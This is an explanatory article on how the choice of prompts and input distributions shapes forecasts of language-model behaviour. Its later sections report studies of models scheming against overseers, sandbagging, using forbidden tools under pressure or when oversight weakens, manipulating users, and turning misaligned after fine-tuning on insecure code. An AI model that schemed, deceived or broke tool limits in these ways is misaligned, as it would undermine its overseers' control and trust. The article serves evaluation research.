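# Prompt sensitivity and the choice of inputs in predictions of language-model behaviour

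## What is a propensity prediction, and why does it need an input distribution?

A propensity prediction is a forecast of how a language model will tend to behave, for instance that it will deceive its users, flatter them, or resist shutdown. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, and today's chatbots and software agents run on such models. Developers need these forecasts to decide whether a model is safe enough to release to the public.

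The same model can behave very differently depending on its prompt. A forecast such as "the next model will deceive its users" is therefore neither true nor false until the forecaster specifies which inputs it covers and how much weight each one gets.

### Prompts and sampled answers

The *prompt* is everything the model receives before it answers, including the user's message, earlier turns of the conversation, attached documents, and the results of any tools the model has called. In many products it begins with a *system prompt* written by the developer or the operator of the product. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, uses this term for the instructions, guidelines and background information given to a model before the user starts interacting with it.

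A system prompt may also assign a *persona*, a character or role that the model speaks and acts as. Training can instil one too. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* that writers on AI often confuse personas with personality. They use "persona" for a set of particulars, such as an occupation, a family and a hobby, and "personality" for a general pattern, such as conscientiousness, that shapes how the persona comes across.

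A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token is a random draw. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) explains that the odds in each draw depend on the model, the prompt and the tokens so far. Each prompt therefore has a distribution of possible answers, which testers can estimate by running the prompt many times and counting how often each answer appears. Testers can also remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding, so that each prompt has a single answer.

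A single answer to each request can give a badly misleading picture of how a model behaves. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five openly available models trained to refuse them. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 1.6% to 63.9%. The requests were the same throughout and used no tricks to get around the models' training.

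### Capability and propensity

Romero and colleagues informally define capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it tends to do. The European code lists the two separately, and deception appears under capabilities as the ability to deceive and under propensities as an example of the tendency to use capabilities harmfully.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks. The system may be fully able to find the most productive allocation but produce a worse one because it favours a certain gender or age group. A test of its scheduling skill would miss this problem if gender and age played no part in the test cases.

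The distinction matters for the choice of prompts. Badly chosen prompts can hide a capability, but a tester needs only one repeatable success to establish it, whether or not the other prompts were well chosen. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) counts a question as within a model's reach if the chance of solving it in one attempt exceeds a small threshold, typically between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. It treats accuracy, the average chance of success in one attempt, as a separate quantity.

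No single response can establish a propensity in the way that one success can establish a capability. Propensity concerns how a model's behaviour is distributed across situations in which it could have acted differently, so the measurement depends on the mix of situations. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object that current practice often reduces behaviour to a single propensity score, which is sensitive to the mix of situations in the benchmark, the fixed set of test items used to calculate it.

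### From one prompt to a rate

The *elicitation probability* p(x) of a behaviour is the chance that one randomly sampled answer to a prompt x shows that behaviour, as judged by a clear yes-or-no test. The term comes from *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). A tester estimates p(x) by sampling many answers to x and taking the fraction that show the behaviour. The value depends on the model, the sampling settings and the yes-or-no test, so all three have to stay fixed while prompts vary.

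An *input distribution* D is a set of possible prompts with a weight D(x) on each, the weights adding up to 1. The *rate* r(D) is the average of p(x) under those weights:

r(D) = Σ D(x) · p(x)

The sum runs over every prompt in the set. The result, r(D), is the chance of seeing the behaviour if someone picks a prompt at random according to the weights and then samples one answer to it. Under greedy decoding, each prompt always gets the same answer, so p(x) is either 0 or 1 and r(D) is the weighted share of prompts that trigger the behaviour. Wu and Hilton (2025) work with this simpler case in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*.

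In the formula, the model determines p and whoever sets up the test chooses D, so a rate is a property of the model and the input distribution together. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about its estimates of how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, which varied substantially both between models and between prompt distributions. The philosopher Karl Popper held a similar view of probability in general. His propensity theory, as described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, treats probabilities as objective properties of experimental setups, which for a language model include the prompts.

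Every measured rate depends on an input distribution D, even if nobody states it. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), a second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, writes 10 inputs for each behaviour. The tested model answers each input 10 times, and the reported rate is the fraction of answers that a judge counts as showing the behaviour. For each behaviour, D therefore gives each of the 10 inputs a weight of one tenth.

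*PropensityBench* (2025) reports, for a stated context such as maximum pressure or no pressure, the proportion of scenarios in which the model ever picks a misaligned tool. Every scenario counts equally. The model gets up to 12 turns at each level of pressure, and its later prompts contain the results of its own earlier actions. So for agents, D has to cover both the opening situation and the rules by which the simulated world responds.

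A precisely specified D can still represent ordinary use poorly. Wu and Hilton specify their distributions exactly, for example as strings of random hexadecimal characters or random English words, but users hardly ever type such strings. Eshra and colleagues generate prompts by a fixed mathematical procedure, so every model has the same reference distribution, but they caution that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour will occur in deployment.

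### A worked example

The following figures are invented. Suppose a model handles three kinds of request. Most are ordinary. In some, the model's instructions give it a goal that conflicts with what its operators want. A few include both such a conflict and a threat, such as an email about plans to replace the model with another one.

| Kind of request | Chance of misbehaviour | Weight in an everyday mix | Weight in a stress-test mix |
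|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02% | 99.9% | 10% |
| Goal conflict | 5% | 0.09% | 30% |
| Goal conflict and threat | 60% | 0.01% | 60% |
| **Rate r(D)** | | **about 0.03%** | **about 37.5%** |

For the everyday mix, the sum is 0.999 × 0.0002 + 0.0009 × 0.05 + 0.0001 × 0.6 = 0.0003048. For the stress-test mix, it is 0.1 × 0.0002 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.37502. The second rate is more than 1,200 times the first, even though the model is the same.

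The everyday figure also depends heavily on the share of rare requests. A million requests with that mix would produce, on average, about 200 cases of misbehaviour from ordinary requests, 45 from goal conflicts and 60 from conflicts with a threat. The two kinds of conflict together make up only 0.1% of requests but produce about a third of the misbehaviour. If conflicts with a threat made up 0.1% of requests instead of 0.01%, with correspondingly fewer ordinary requests, the overall rate would nearly triple, to about 0.08%. A forecaster would therefore need a fairly accurate estimate of how common these conflicts are to predict the overall rate.

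The table simplifies by giving each kind of request a single chance of misbehaviour. Real requests with a goal conflict would vary, with some almost never leading to misbehaviour and others often doing so. The 5% in the middle row is therefore itself a rate over some distribution of goal-conflict requests, so naming a category of prompts narrows D but doesn't fully specify it.

### Four kinds of claim

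"The next model will deceive its users" could mean at least four things, and different evidence would refute each.

A prediction that a model will deceive could be an existence claim, meaning that some prompt makes the model deceive. One example proves such a claim, but a failed search does not refute it, because the number of untried prompts is practically endless. To make the claim refutable, its author has to name a set of prompts small enough to try in full and a minimum value of p(x), the probability that the model deceives on prompt x. The minimum is needed because random sampling gives almost any answer some tiny chance of appearing. Red teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model fail, produces evidence for existence claims. Eshra and colleagues point out that it shows where and how a model fails, but not how likely the model is to fail on an independently chosen set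 of prompts. Researchers also disagree about how much a failure in a contrived scenario reveals about the model's behaviour in other situations.

A universal claim is the reverse, that the model never deceives on any input in a stated set. A single counterexample refutes it, however rare that input is in practice, so the claim requires specifying the set but not how likely each input is. It is hard to confirm, because if the true probability of deception is far below 1/n, n random draws will almost always show no cases. Wu and Hilton note that such a result cannot be used to distinguish a probability of 1 in 10 billion from one that is 10 billion times smaller. Testing each input only once can also make a universal claim look true when it is false. In the experiment by Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B's single greedy answers were harmless for more than 98% of the harmful requests, but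 repeated sampling produced a harmful answer for most of those requests.

An effect claim says that some feature of the prompt changes the behaviour, for example that a threat makes deception more likely. It can be tested by running the same prompts with and without the threat. If the threat doesn't raise the rate of deception, and sampling noise can't explain the result, the claim is wrong. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) tests claims of this form for 12 features of a scenario. In the invented example, adding a threat to a goal conflict raises misbehaviour from 5% to 60% in both the everyday mix and the stress-test mix, so the forecaster doesn't need to know how common threats are. The average effect can still depend on the balance of tasks in D, because a threat might raise deception in office correspondence and lower it in programming tasks.

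The final claim, a rate claim, is that the model deceives in 2% of cases drawn from D. Because D is specified, this is easy to test by drawing 500 prompts from it and sampling one answer to each. If the true rate were 2%, the chance of seeing no deception would be about 1 in 24,000, so finding none would be grounds to reject the claim.

Without D, the forecast is only "the model will deceive 2% of the time". In the worked example, a mix of 96.7% ordinary requests and 3.3% conflicts with a threat gives a rate of 2%. Other mixes can give any rate between 0.02% and 60%, because the average moves smoothly as weight shifts from one kind of request to another. If the forecast means that *some* mix yields 2%, it is almost certainly true but almost uninformative. It could instead mean that *every* mix yields 2%, but that would require p(x) to be exactly 2% for every prompt, which is not a serious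 possibility for a real model.

The forecaster presumably meant neither, and had some ordinary mix of requests in mind. But if a tester then measures 0.03%, the forecaster can say the prompts were too tame, and if the tester measures 37.5%, that they were too hostile. Popper held that a theory is no longer scientific once its defenders have permanently protected it from refutation with untestable additions like these. This can happen even when the forecaster is acting in good faith, because the original wording doesn't rule out either reply.

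## How much do formatting and rewording change behaviour?

A forecaster can specify the subject of a request, the user's goal and the available tools without specifying the wording or format. A *meaning-preserving variation* changes the wording or format of a prompt but leaves the request the same. For example, a user could ask "Do you agree with this statement?" or "Is this a statement you agree with?", and a quiz could label its answer options with letters or numbers. If such changes strongly affected behaviour, a forecaster would have to specify prompts down to the punctuation.

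In tests of recent models, careful rewording has changed the average rate of a behaviour by between no detectable amount and about 14 percentage points. Individual answers change more often than the averages suggest, although some would have changed without any rewording. Early studies found far larger effects on accuracy, mostly in models that were small or are now old, and researchers dispute how much of those effects came from poor scoring.

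### Early evidence from accuracy tests

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote rules that generate equivalent layouts of the same prompt. The rules vary capitalization, spacing, the mark between a label and its text, and the numbering of answer options. The researchers compared accuracy across layouts on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, keeping each prompt's worked examples the same.

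In the most extreme case, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from 2023, differed by 76 percentage points between equivalent formats. The typical effect was much smaller, with a median gap of 7.5 points across models and tasks between the best and worst of ten randomly chosen formats. Over 320 formats, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points and a largest gap of 56. The gap between best and worst can grow but never shrink as testers try more formats, so these figures describe the range of possible results and are a poor guide to the error from picking one format at random.

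Sclar and colleagues also found that a format's performance with one model was only weakly related to its performance with another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least 2 points under one format, the order reversed by at least 2 points under a different format about 14% of the time. This is a *prompt-by-model interaction*, meaning that the ranking of the models depends on the prompt. It harms comparisons more than a uniform shift in scores would, because a uniform shift leaves the ranking unchanged.

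A model's average score can also stay the same across prompts while its answers to individual questions change. *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore measured sensitivity one question at a time. It used 12 versions of each question and calculated the share of prompt pairs in which the model was right under one prompt and wrong under the other. If a model answers correctly under 11 of the 12 prompts, 11 of the 66 pairs disagree, which gives a score of 0.17. If it answers correctly under nine, the score is 0.41.

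Larger models were often steadier on this measure, but not always. On a set of programming problems, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the strongest models of 2024, scored 0.15 and 0.14, while Llama-3-70B scored a steadier 0.07 despite solving fewer problems on average. Zhuo and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B tended to fail the hard problems under every wording, while GPT-4o often solved them under some wordings and failed under others. They also found that models were steadiest on questions where they gave their chosen answer a high probability. That makes sense if rewording shifts the probabilities only slightly, so that the answer changes only when another was already almost as likely.

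*DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) is a far larger data set, with 250 million model outputs and more than 6,500 versions of each question. One of its models, OLMo, scored anywhere from 1% to 99% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, depending on the prompt. That range overstates the effect of wording, because the versions also differed in the number of worked examples and the order of the answer options. One of the orders always put the correct option first, so a model that tended to choose the first option would do extremely well in that order and badly in others. For Mistral, another of the models, instruction wording alone made a difference of 8% in accuracy. All the models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards.

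### Was the scoring to blame?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that much of the reported sensitivity came from how researchers marked the answers. One common method compares the probabilities the model gives to the answer options and counts the most probable as its choice, without having the model write an answer. Sclar and colleagues relied mainly on this method. Another method searches the model's text for an answer in an expected form, so a correct answer in other words counts as wrong. With this second method, a new template can lower a model's score just by changing how the model phrases its answers.

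Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They replaced rigid marking with a second language model, the judge, which reads the question, the correct answer and the response, and decides whether the response is right. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the score of Google's Gemma-2 under rigid marking ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

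Model rankings also became steadier. For the four open models on the same benchmark, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means that all templates rank the models in the same order. On a mathematics benchmark whose marking rules already recognised equivalent expressions, switching to the judge made almost no difference. This supports the argument because it suggests that crude rules caused the problem and that good rules work about as well as a judge.

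Some sensitivity remained, however. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the same four models reached a rank correlation of only 0.50 even with the judge. People also marked answers by hand for 50 questions and one model per benchmark. Across the 12 templates, the answer changed between right and wrong at least once for 27% of all the questions and 48% of those from GPQA Diamond. The averages held steady because these changes mostly cancelled out.

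Hua and colleagues did not rerun LLaMA-2 on the tasks that Sclar and colleagues used, so we don't know how much of the 76-point gap came from the scoring method. Their experiment still gives good reason to distrust any large wording effect measured with rigid scoring, but they tested only accuracy, and mostly on small models.

### From accuracy to behaviour

Testing whether a model deceives or flatters differs from testing its knowledge in two ways. First, there is usually no answer key, so the marking depends entirely on the test that defines the behaviour, and a crude test can be badly wrong. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that a simple text-matching detector missed most of the unsafe answers to harmful requests. Second, many behaviours depend on inclination, and a model may be almost equally inclined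 to act either way. If small changes to a prompt matter most in such cases, behaviour could be more sensitive to wording than knowledge is.

In July 2026 a small team spent five days testing how rewording and reformatting prompts affects model behaviour. They tested 14 models of widely differing ability for honesty, persuasion and sycophancy, which is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the starting prompts in 26 ways, from typos and formatting changes to changes of tone, sentiment and framing. Judge models classified answers by whether they were honest or whether they attempted to persuade, and rated sycophancy from 0 to 1. The team expected more capable models to be less affected, and deeper changes to have larger effects than surface ones.

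The data did not clearly support either expectation. Effects that appeared in one model or test generally did not appear in others. The exception was hypothetical framing, which consistently raised sycophancy. The increase was larger in less capable models, although a few weak Llama models accounted for most of that trend.

The study was too small to support strong conclusions. It used only two starting prompts each for honesty and persuasion and three for sycophancy, so a quirk of one prompt could dominate a result. The team sampled each original prompt 20 times but each variation only four times. If a model answers a prompt dishonestly half the time, four samples have a one-in-eight chance of being all honest or all dishonest, which would look like a large effect of wording. Many scores were also near 0 or 1, so they could move very little in one direction.

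The finding on hypothetical framing also needs caution because 26 variations and three tests give 78 combinations, of which about four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance alone. The team acknowledged the risk of cherry-picking but pointed out that earlier research had already found that hypothetical framing weakens models' safeguards. The result is therefore plausible, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

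### Comparing rewordings with identical repeats

Because sampled answers vary, a changed answer after a rewording proves nothing by itself. Suppose a model says yes to a question with probability p however the question is worded. If a tester asks it in three wordings, the chance that the three answers do not all agree is

1 − p³ − (1 − p)³ = 3p(1 − p)

This comes to 75% for p = 0.5 and is still about 6% for p = 0.02. A study that counted these disagreements as sensitivity to wording would report a sizeable effect where none exists.

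To control for this, the tester also sends the original prompt unchanged and counts how often the answer changes anyway. This identical-prompt control must use as many attempts as the test of reworded prompts, because more attempts give more chances to disagree. If each answer has a 2% chance of differing from the model's usual one, going from three answers to five raises the chance of a disagreement from about 6% to nearly 10%, even when wording has no effect.

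Testers usually request greedy decoding by setting the temperature to zero, but they still need the control because the output of commercial services can vary even then. When Zhou and colleagues repeated identical prompts to DeepSeek-V3 at temperature zero, 98% of the repeats differed in their text.

Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, used the control in a study of social bias. They asked eight models whether they agreed with each of 200 stereotype statements, using five equivalent questions such as the two quoted at the beginning of this section. All the questions required a yes or no, and the temperature was zero. The answer changed at least once across the five wordings for 17.1% of the 1,600 model-statement pairs.

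For a fair comparison, the researchers took 40 of the statements for each model and sent the same prompt three times. The answer changed in 6.25% of cases, compared with an average of 10.5% across three different wordings. About three-fifths of the apparent sensitivity therefore occurred without any rewording.

The remaining difference is 4.25 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.97 to 7.47. That interval treats each combination of model and statement as independent. When the researchers allowed for correlation between answers from the same model, the interval widened to −0.53 to 8.97, which includes zero. The difference ranged from −8.25 to +15 points across models. The data suggest a modest effect of wording across this group, but they do not show that wording affects every model.

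Average scores also changed with the wording. Between the wordings with the most and least agreement, the rate of agreement with stereotypes differed by 6.5 points for Gemini 3 Flash, 10 points for GPT-5.4 and 13 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across all eight models, the difference ranged from 5 to 14 points. Rankings changed less. Four of the five wordings each reversed at most one of the 28 pairs of models relative to the overall ranking. The fifth, "Taking the statement as written, do you agree with it?", reversed four pairs, mostly among models in the middle. A forecast that one of these models will agree with 30% of the statements would therefore need either a fixed question or a wide margin of error. The same model agreed least under every wording, so a forecast naming that model would have been correct whichever wording was used.

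Zhou and colleagues tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on 370 harmful requests, each in its original form and four others, including a paraphrase and a translation. The average share of unsafe answers varied little across the forms, from 8% to 13%. But depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests got a safe answer in their original form and an unsafe one in at least one other form.

Chance explained none of the difference here. When the researchers sent each original request five times to two of the models, the text often varied but the verdict of safe or unsafe never changed. Changing the form of the requests produced new unsafe answers for 6.2% of them on one model and 9.2% on the other. Some harmless requests were also refused only after rewording. These opposite changes help explain why average behaviour can look stable.

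The background rate of change was thus 6.25% in one experiment and zero in the other, and no one could have assumed either figure in advance. The share of requests that fail under *any* of several forms is evidence about whether some form can cause a failure, rather than how often failures occur. That share can rise but not fall as testers add forms. The stable averages matter more for forecasting the rate over all the versions together.

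### When the wording changes the request

Some of the largest effects come from prompts that are only roughly equivalent. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) studied what happens when a user contradicts a model's correct answer and insists on a false one. They had a standard script for the contradiction, and two of the researchers independently wrote six alternatives each before testing any of them on a model. The team ran all 12 alternatives on three small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

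With the alternative wordings, the model adopted the false answer on a smaller share of questions than with the standard script. The average drop was 13 percentage points for Qwen 3.5 4B, 22 for Llama 3.2 3B and 29 for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The effects also varied between templates, with standard deviations of 8 to 13 points. Testing only the standard script would therefore have suggested that these models give in far more readily than they do under most of the other wordings.

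Random sampling is unlikely to explain these differences. The models ran at temperature zero on local machines, and when the researchers sent 276 prompts three times each in a related experiment, each prompt produced the same output every time. But the comparison used few questions, because it included only those that the model had first answered correctly in two wordings. Qwen had 36 such questions, so its range of −22 to +8 points across templates amounts to between eight fewer and three more false answers than under the standard script.

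It is also doubtful whether the templates count as rewordings, since each was a fresh attempt at applying pressure and some may have been more forceful than others. The experiment shows that "the user contradicts the model" is too loose a description of an input, but not how much a faithful paraphrase of one template would change the score.

Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, tested something closer to pure paraphrase. They had a language model write 50 versions of the question "Which of these two names do you prefer?" They then gave pairs of names, numbers and fictional cities to five fairly recent models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Most of the five were the smaller and cheaper models in their families.

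The researchers split the variation in the results into parts due to the prompt, the pair of items, and sampling noise. The prompt accounted for about 1% to 20% of the total, depending on the model and the type of item, while noise accounted for more than half in every case. The variation due to the prompt corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 3 to 10 percentage points in how often a given kind of item won. For Gemini 3 Flash, the prompt's effect on choices between names and between numbers was too small to distinguish from noise.

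One outlier among the 50 versions, "Regarding these two names, which one would you put first?", almost always produced the alphabetically earlier name. That is a sensible answer to a question about order, so the paraphrasing model had evidently changed the request. Another outlier, "Please identify your preferred option among these two names", has no such explanation. Differences between automatic paraphrases can therefore reflect either sensitivity to wording or a change of meaning, and the only way to tell which is to read the prompts.

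The same doubt applies to the hypothetical framing in the July 2026 project. A user who asks for an opinion on a plan they are about to carry out wants something different from a user who asks about an imaginary plan, even if the plans are identical. A model could reasonably be more agreeable when nothing depends on its answer. If so, the project's one consistent result came from changing the situation, which is a stronger intervention than changing the wording.

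### What is known about recent models

Studies that check their paraphrases tend to find small effects on averages. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (October 2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 questions about what to deal with first in a given situation. Two other models compared each rewrite with its original, and the researchers dropped any that either judge rejected, which left 262. They detected no statistically reliable shift in what models put first across the four models they tested. The same filtering would probably have removed a version like "which one would you put first?" from the study of preferences. Individual answers can still change in both directions when the average is stable, as Zhou and colleagues found.

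The effects of other prompt features also seem fairly stable under rewording. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) measured how much frontier models manipulate others as their instructions become more permissive. In a preregistered check, the researchers wrote two more wordings for each of five levels of instruction, which ranged from forbidding manipulation to permitting it. The slope linking permissiveness to manipulation was 0.095, 0.092 and 0.078 under the three wordings on one task, and 0.034, 0.031 and 0.029 on another. The ranking of the models was the same each time.

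The size of an effect can vary with wording even when its direction does not. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), which also used a pre-registered test, examined instructions that make programming agents reason for longer. Telling an agent to consider multiple approaches increased its reasoning under all four wordings and on all three models. But a concise wording roughly tripled the amount of reasoning, while a verbose one multiplied it by 6.7. Adding neutral text of the same length changed almost nothing, so the extra words mattered because of their meaning. A forecast that reasoning would triple would have been right about the direction under every wording but far off on the size under some.

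Given these results, the 76-point gap is a poor guide to how recent models respond to an ordinary paraphrase. The results don't show how sensitive the strongest current models are, because the experiments that tested both reworded prompts and exact repeats used small models or models that were no longer the strongest by late 2026, and larger models have not been reliably steadier in the past. Until someone repeats those experiments on a new model, forecasting its behaviour on one exact prompt is much riskier than forecasting its average rate over many wordings.

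## How much do system prompts, pressure and personas change behaviour?

Developers and users change a model's circumstances when they give it a goal, set it a deadline, assign it a role or write to it in another language. These changes can affect average behaviour much more than a careful paraphrase, which leaves the request and its circumstances the same. In one benchmark, escalating pressure raised the share of scenarios in which Gemini 2.0 Flash used a forbidden tool from 3.7% to 77.8%, but raised Claude Sonnet 4's share only from 3.6% to 12.2%.

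The size of a change to the prompt poorly predicts the size of its effect. Some elaborate system prompts barely affect behaviour, while a single line about the answer's format can greatly change the behaviour of a model with the wrong training.

### Telling a model how much its goal matters

Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* used two main kinds of instruction to test AI models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal against the wishes of the people in charge. The strong version gave the model a goal, told it to make sure it achieved that goal in the long term, and added "Nothing else matters." The plain version only stated the goal. For one of the seven tasks, which checks whether a model deliberately underperforms, the testers replaced the plain version with a prompt with no goal.

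Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and the released version. When the system prompt gave a plain goal or no goal, the released version schemed about half as often as the early one across the seven tasks, a statistically significant drop. With the strong instruction, the overall rates did not differ significantly, and the released version schemed less on four tasks and more on three. A forecast that the released version would scheme less would have been right with a plain goal or no goal, but unsupported with the strong instruction.

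Apollo Research originally expected the strong instruction to override a model's own inclinations, so that the results would show only whether the model could recognise scheming as a useful strategy. It no longer interprets them that way, because a model that schemes in 70% of runs could be more capable than one that schemes in 30%, or just more willing. A plain goal also mixes capability with willingness. Apollo regards only the task without a goal as a clean measure of propensity, because there the prompt does not supply the motive.

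System prompts in real products seldom resemble the strong instruction. In *Understanding when and why agents scheme*, Hopman, Elstner and colleagues tested four realistic settings in which an agent could scheme to preserve itself, gain resources or protect its goals. They varied the model, its system prompt, its tools and features of its environment, such as the stakes and the degree of oversight. According to Elstner, the baseline rate of scheming was close to zero, except for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, at 3% in one setting. Passages that the researchers wrote to encourage agency and goal-directedness could produce high rates of scheming, but passages taken from the system prompts of real agent products rarely did.

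The same model can scheme often under a purpose-written system prompt and almost never at baseline. The high rates show that some system prompts make these agents scheme, and the near-zero baseline suggests that few current products use such prompts.

### Raising the pressure in steps

*PropensityBench* gives an agent a task and two tools that could complete it. The instructions forbid one of the tools and describe the harm it would do. The permitted tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that the fault lies in the underlying system, not in its call. The agent then receives up to 12 increasingly urgent messages. Depending on the run, they concern time, money, scarce resources, threats to the agent itself, a chance to gain power, or weakening oversight. The run ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool or no messages remain.

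The researchers tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025. Four of them had almost the same rate of misuse before any pressure:

| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% | 48.5% |
| **Average of all 12 models** | **18.6%** | **46.9%** | **64.2%** |

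The four models are within 1.3 percentage points of one another without pressure and as much as 66 points apart with it, so nobody could have predicted the second column from the first.

Part of the increase comes from the agent having more chances to use the forbidden tool, since it has up to 12 turns in the no-pressure condition but up to 156 over a full run. If the pressure messages had no effect and Gemini 2.0 Flash had an independent 3.7% chance of failing at each of the 13 levels (one without pressure and 12 with it), it would still fail at least once in about 39% of runs (1 − 0.963¹³). Its actual rate was twice that, so something about the later levels probably did make misuse more likely. Claude Sonnet 4's final rate was far below the equivalent figure, which suggests that its chances of failing were not independent across levels and that it mostly kept resisting in scenarios where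 it had resisted at first.

More than 90% of GPT-4o's misuse came immediately after a message, which also suggests that the messages contributed to it. But the permitted tool kept failing when the agent used it, and that is a form of pressure too. Separating the two effects would require a run of equal length with neutral messages.

The last column of the table shows what happened when the researchers gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name. In an example from Scale AI, which helped build *PropensityBench*, "use_fake_data" becomes "use_synthetic_data". The tool's function stayed the same, and the instructions still forbade it by name and described the consequences. Renaming the tool raised misuse by OpenAI's o4-mini from 15.8% to 59.3%, but raised it by less than one percentage point for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The change involves only a few words, but its average effect of 17 points is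 larger than the effects of careful paraphrase on average behaviour.

### Cues left over from training

Small cues can have even larger effects when they resemble something in a model's training. Developers often *fine-tune* a model, training it further on a narrower set of examples. If those examples show one kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, the model can start to behave badly on unrelated subjects too. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

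*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested several supposed remedies, including diluting the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on such mixtures and asked them eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, sampling 100 answers to each. Without a system prompt, both models appeared almost free of misalignment. Misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and below 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up as much as 90% of the mixture.

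The researchers then used a system prompt to request the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the training code. The rates rose to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1 when 20% of the mixture was insecure code. Further training on up to 10,000 harmless conversations did not remove the effect.

In a second experiment, the bad examples were all recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. GPT-4o, trained on a set in which 20% of the examples were these recipes, gave no misaligned answers when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, which a tester using only the standard questions would have missed.

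Researchers cannot always tell which prompts will act as cues by reading them. Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds to the training prompts a statement that requests or excuses the bad behaviour, so that the model does not learn it as a general habit. Dubiński and colleagues found that system prompts resembling this statement in form could bring the behaviour back, even when they meant the opposite. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares prompts by the activity they produce inside the model. Prompts that produced activity more similar to the inoculation statement's brought the behaviour back more strongly, and this similarity predicted the strength of the effect better than comparisons of the text alone.

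*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that paraphrasing a prompt, or adding a random token to the end, can change how misaligned a fine-tuned model appears. The paper also reports that these shifts are harder to predict than those caused by changing the prompt's meaning.

All these models came from small, artificial experiments. Dubiński and colleagues argue that commercial training could have the same result, because any bad examples that get into the training data by accident are also diluted with good ones. If so, someone outside the company would not know which cues to test.

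### Changing the language or the route of access

A forecaster may not think of the user's language or software as part of the situation. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (July 2026), Won, Jang and Kim gave nine models 18 dilemmas with no right answer, such as loyalty against fairness, and required them to answer A or B. They sampled each dilemma 40 times, swapped the labels on half the attempts, and recorded how often the model chose a given side.

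They first ran the test in Korean, then repeated it in English with eight of the models. Between the two languages, how often a model chose a given side of a dilemma changed by about 20 percentage points on average. The majority choice reversed on two to six of the 18 dilemmas, depending on the model. With 40 attempts per condition, sampling noise would produce an average change of at most about 9 points, so it doesn't explain most of the shift.

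How a model was accessed also affected its choices, though unevenly. Claude Opus 4.8's choices differed by 31 points, with four reversals, between Anthropic's subscription command-line program and a direct connection to the model. GPT-5.5's choices moved by less than 1 point between a subscription client and a direct connection, but by 25 points with a third program. These programs add their own system prompts. Adding a typical agent system prompt to the direct connection, with nothing else changed, moved Opus's choices by 17 points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 13. Opus declined to choose on 85 of 720 attempts without the prompt and never declined with it.

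Won and colleagues treat Opus's low readings as a failure of measurement, not as evidence that it holds different values in different programs. Through the subscription program, Opus gave the same letter on 11 of the 18 dilemmas regardless of which option the letter stood for. A model with no preference would do so on about six by chance. Because the researchers had swapped the labels, repeating one letter counted as an even split between the two values, so a model that was ignoring the content looked neutral. The number of such dilemmas fell to seven over the direct connection and to four when Opus could reason at length before answering.

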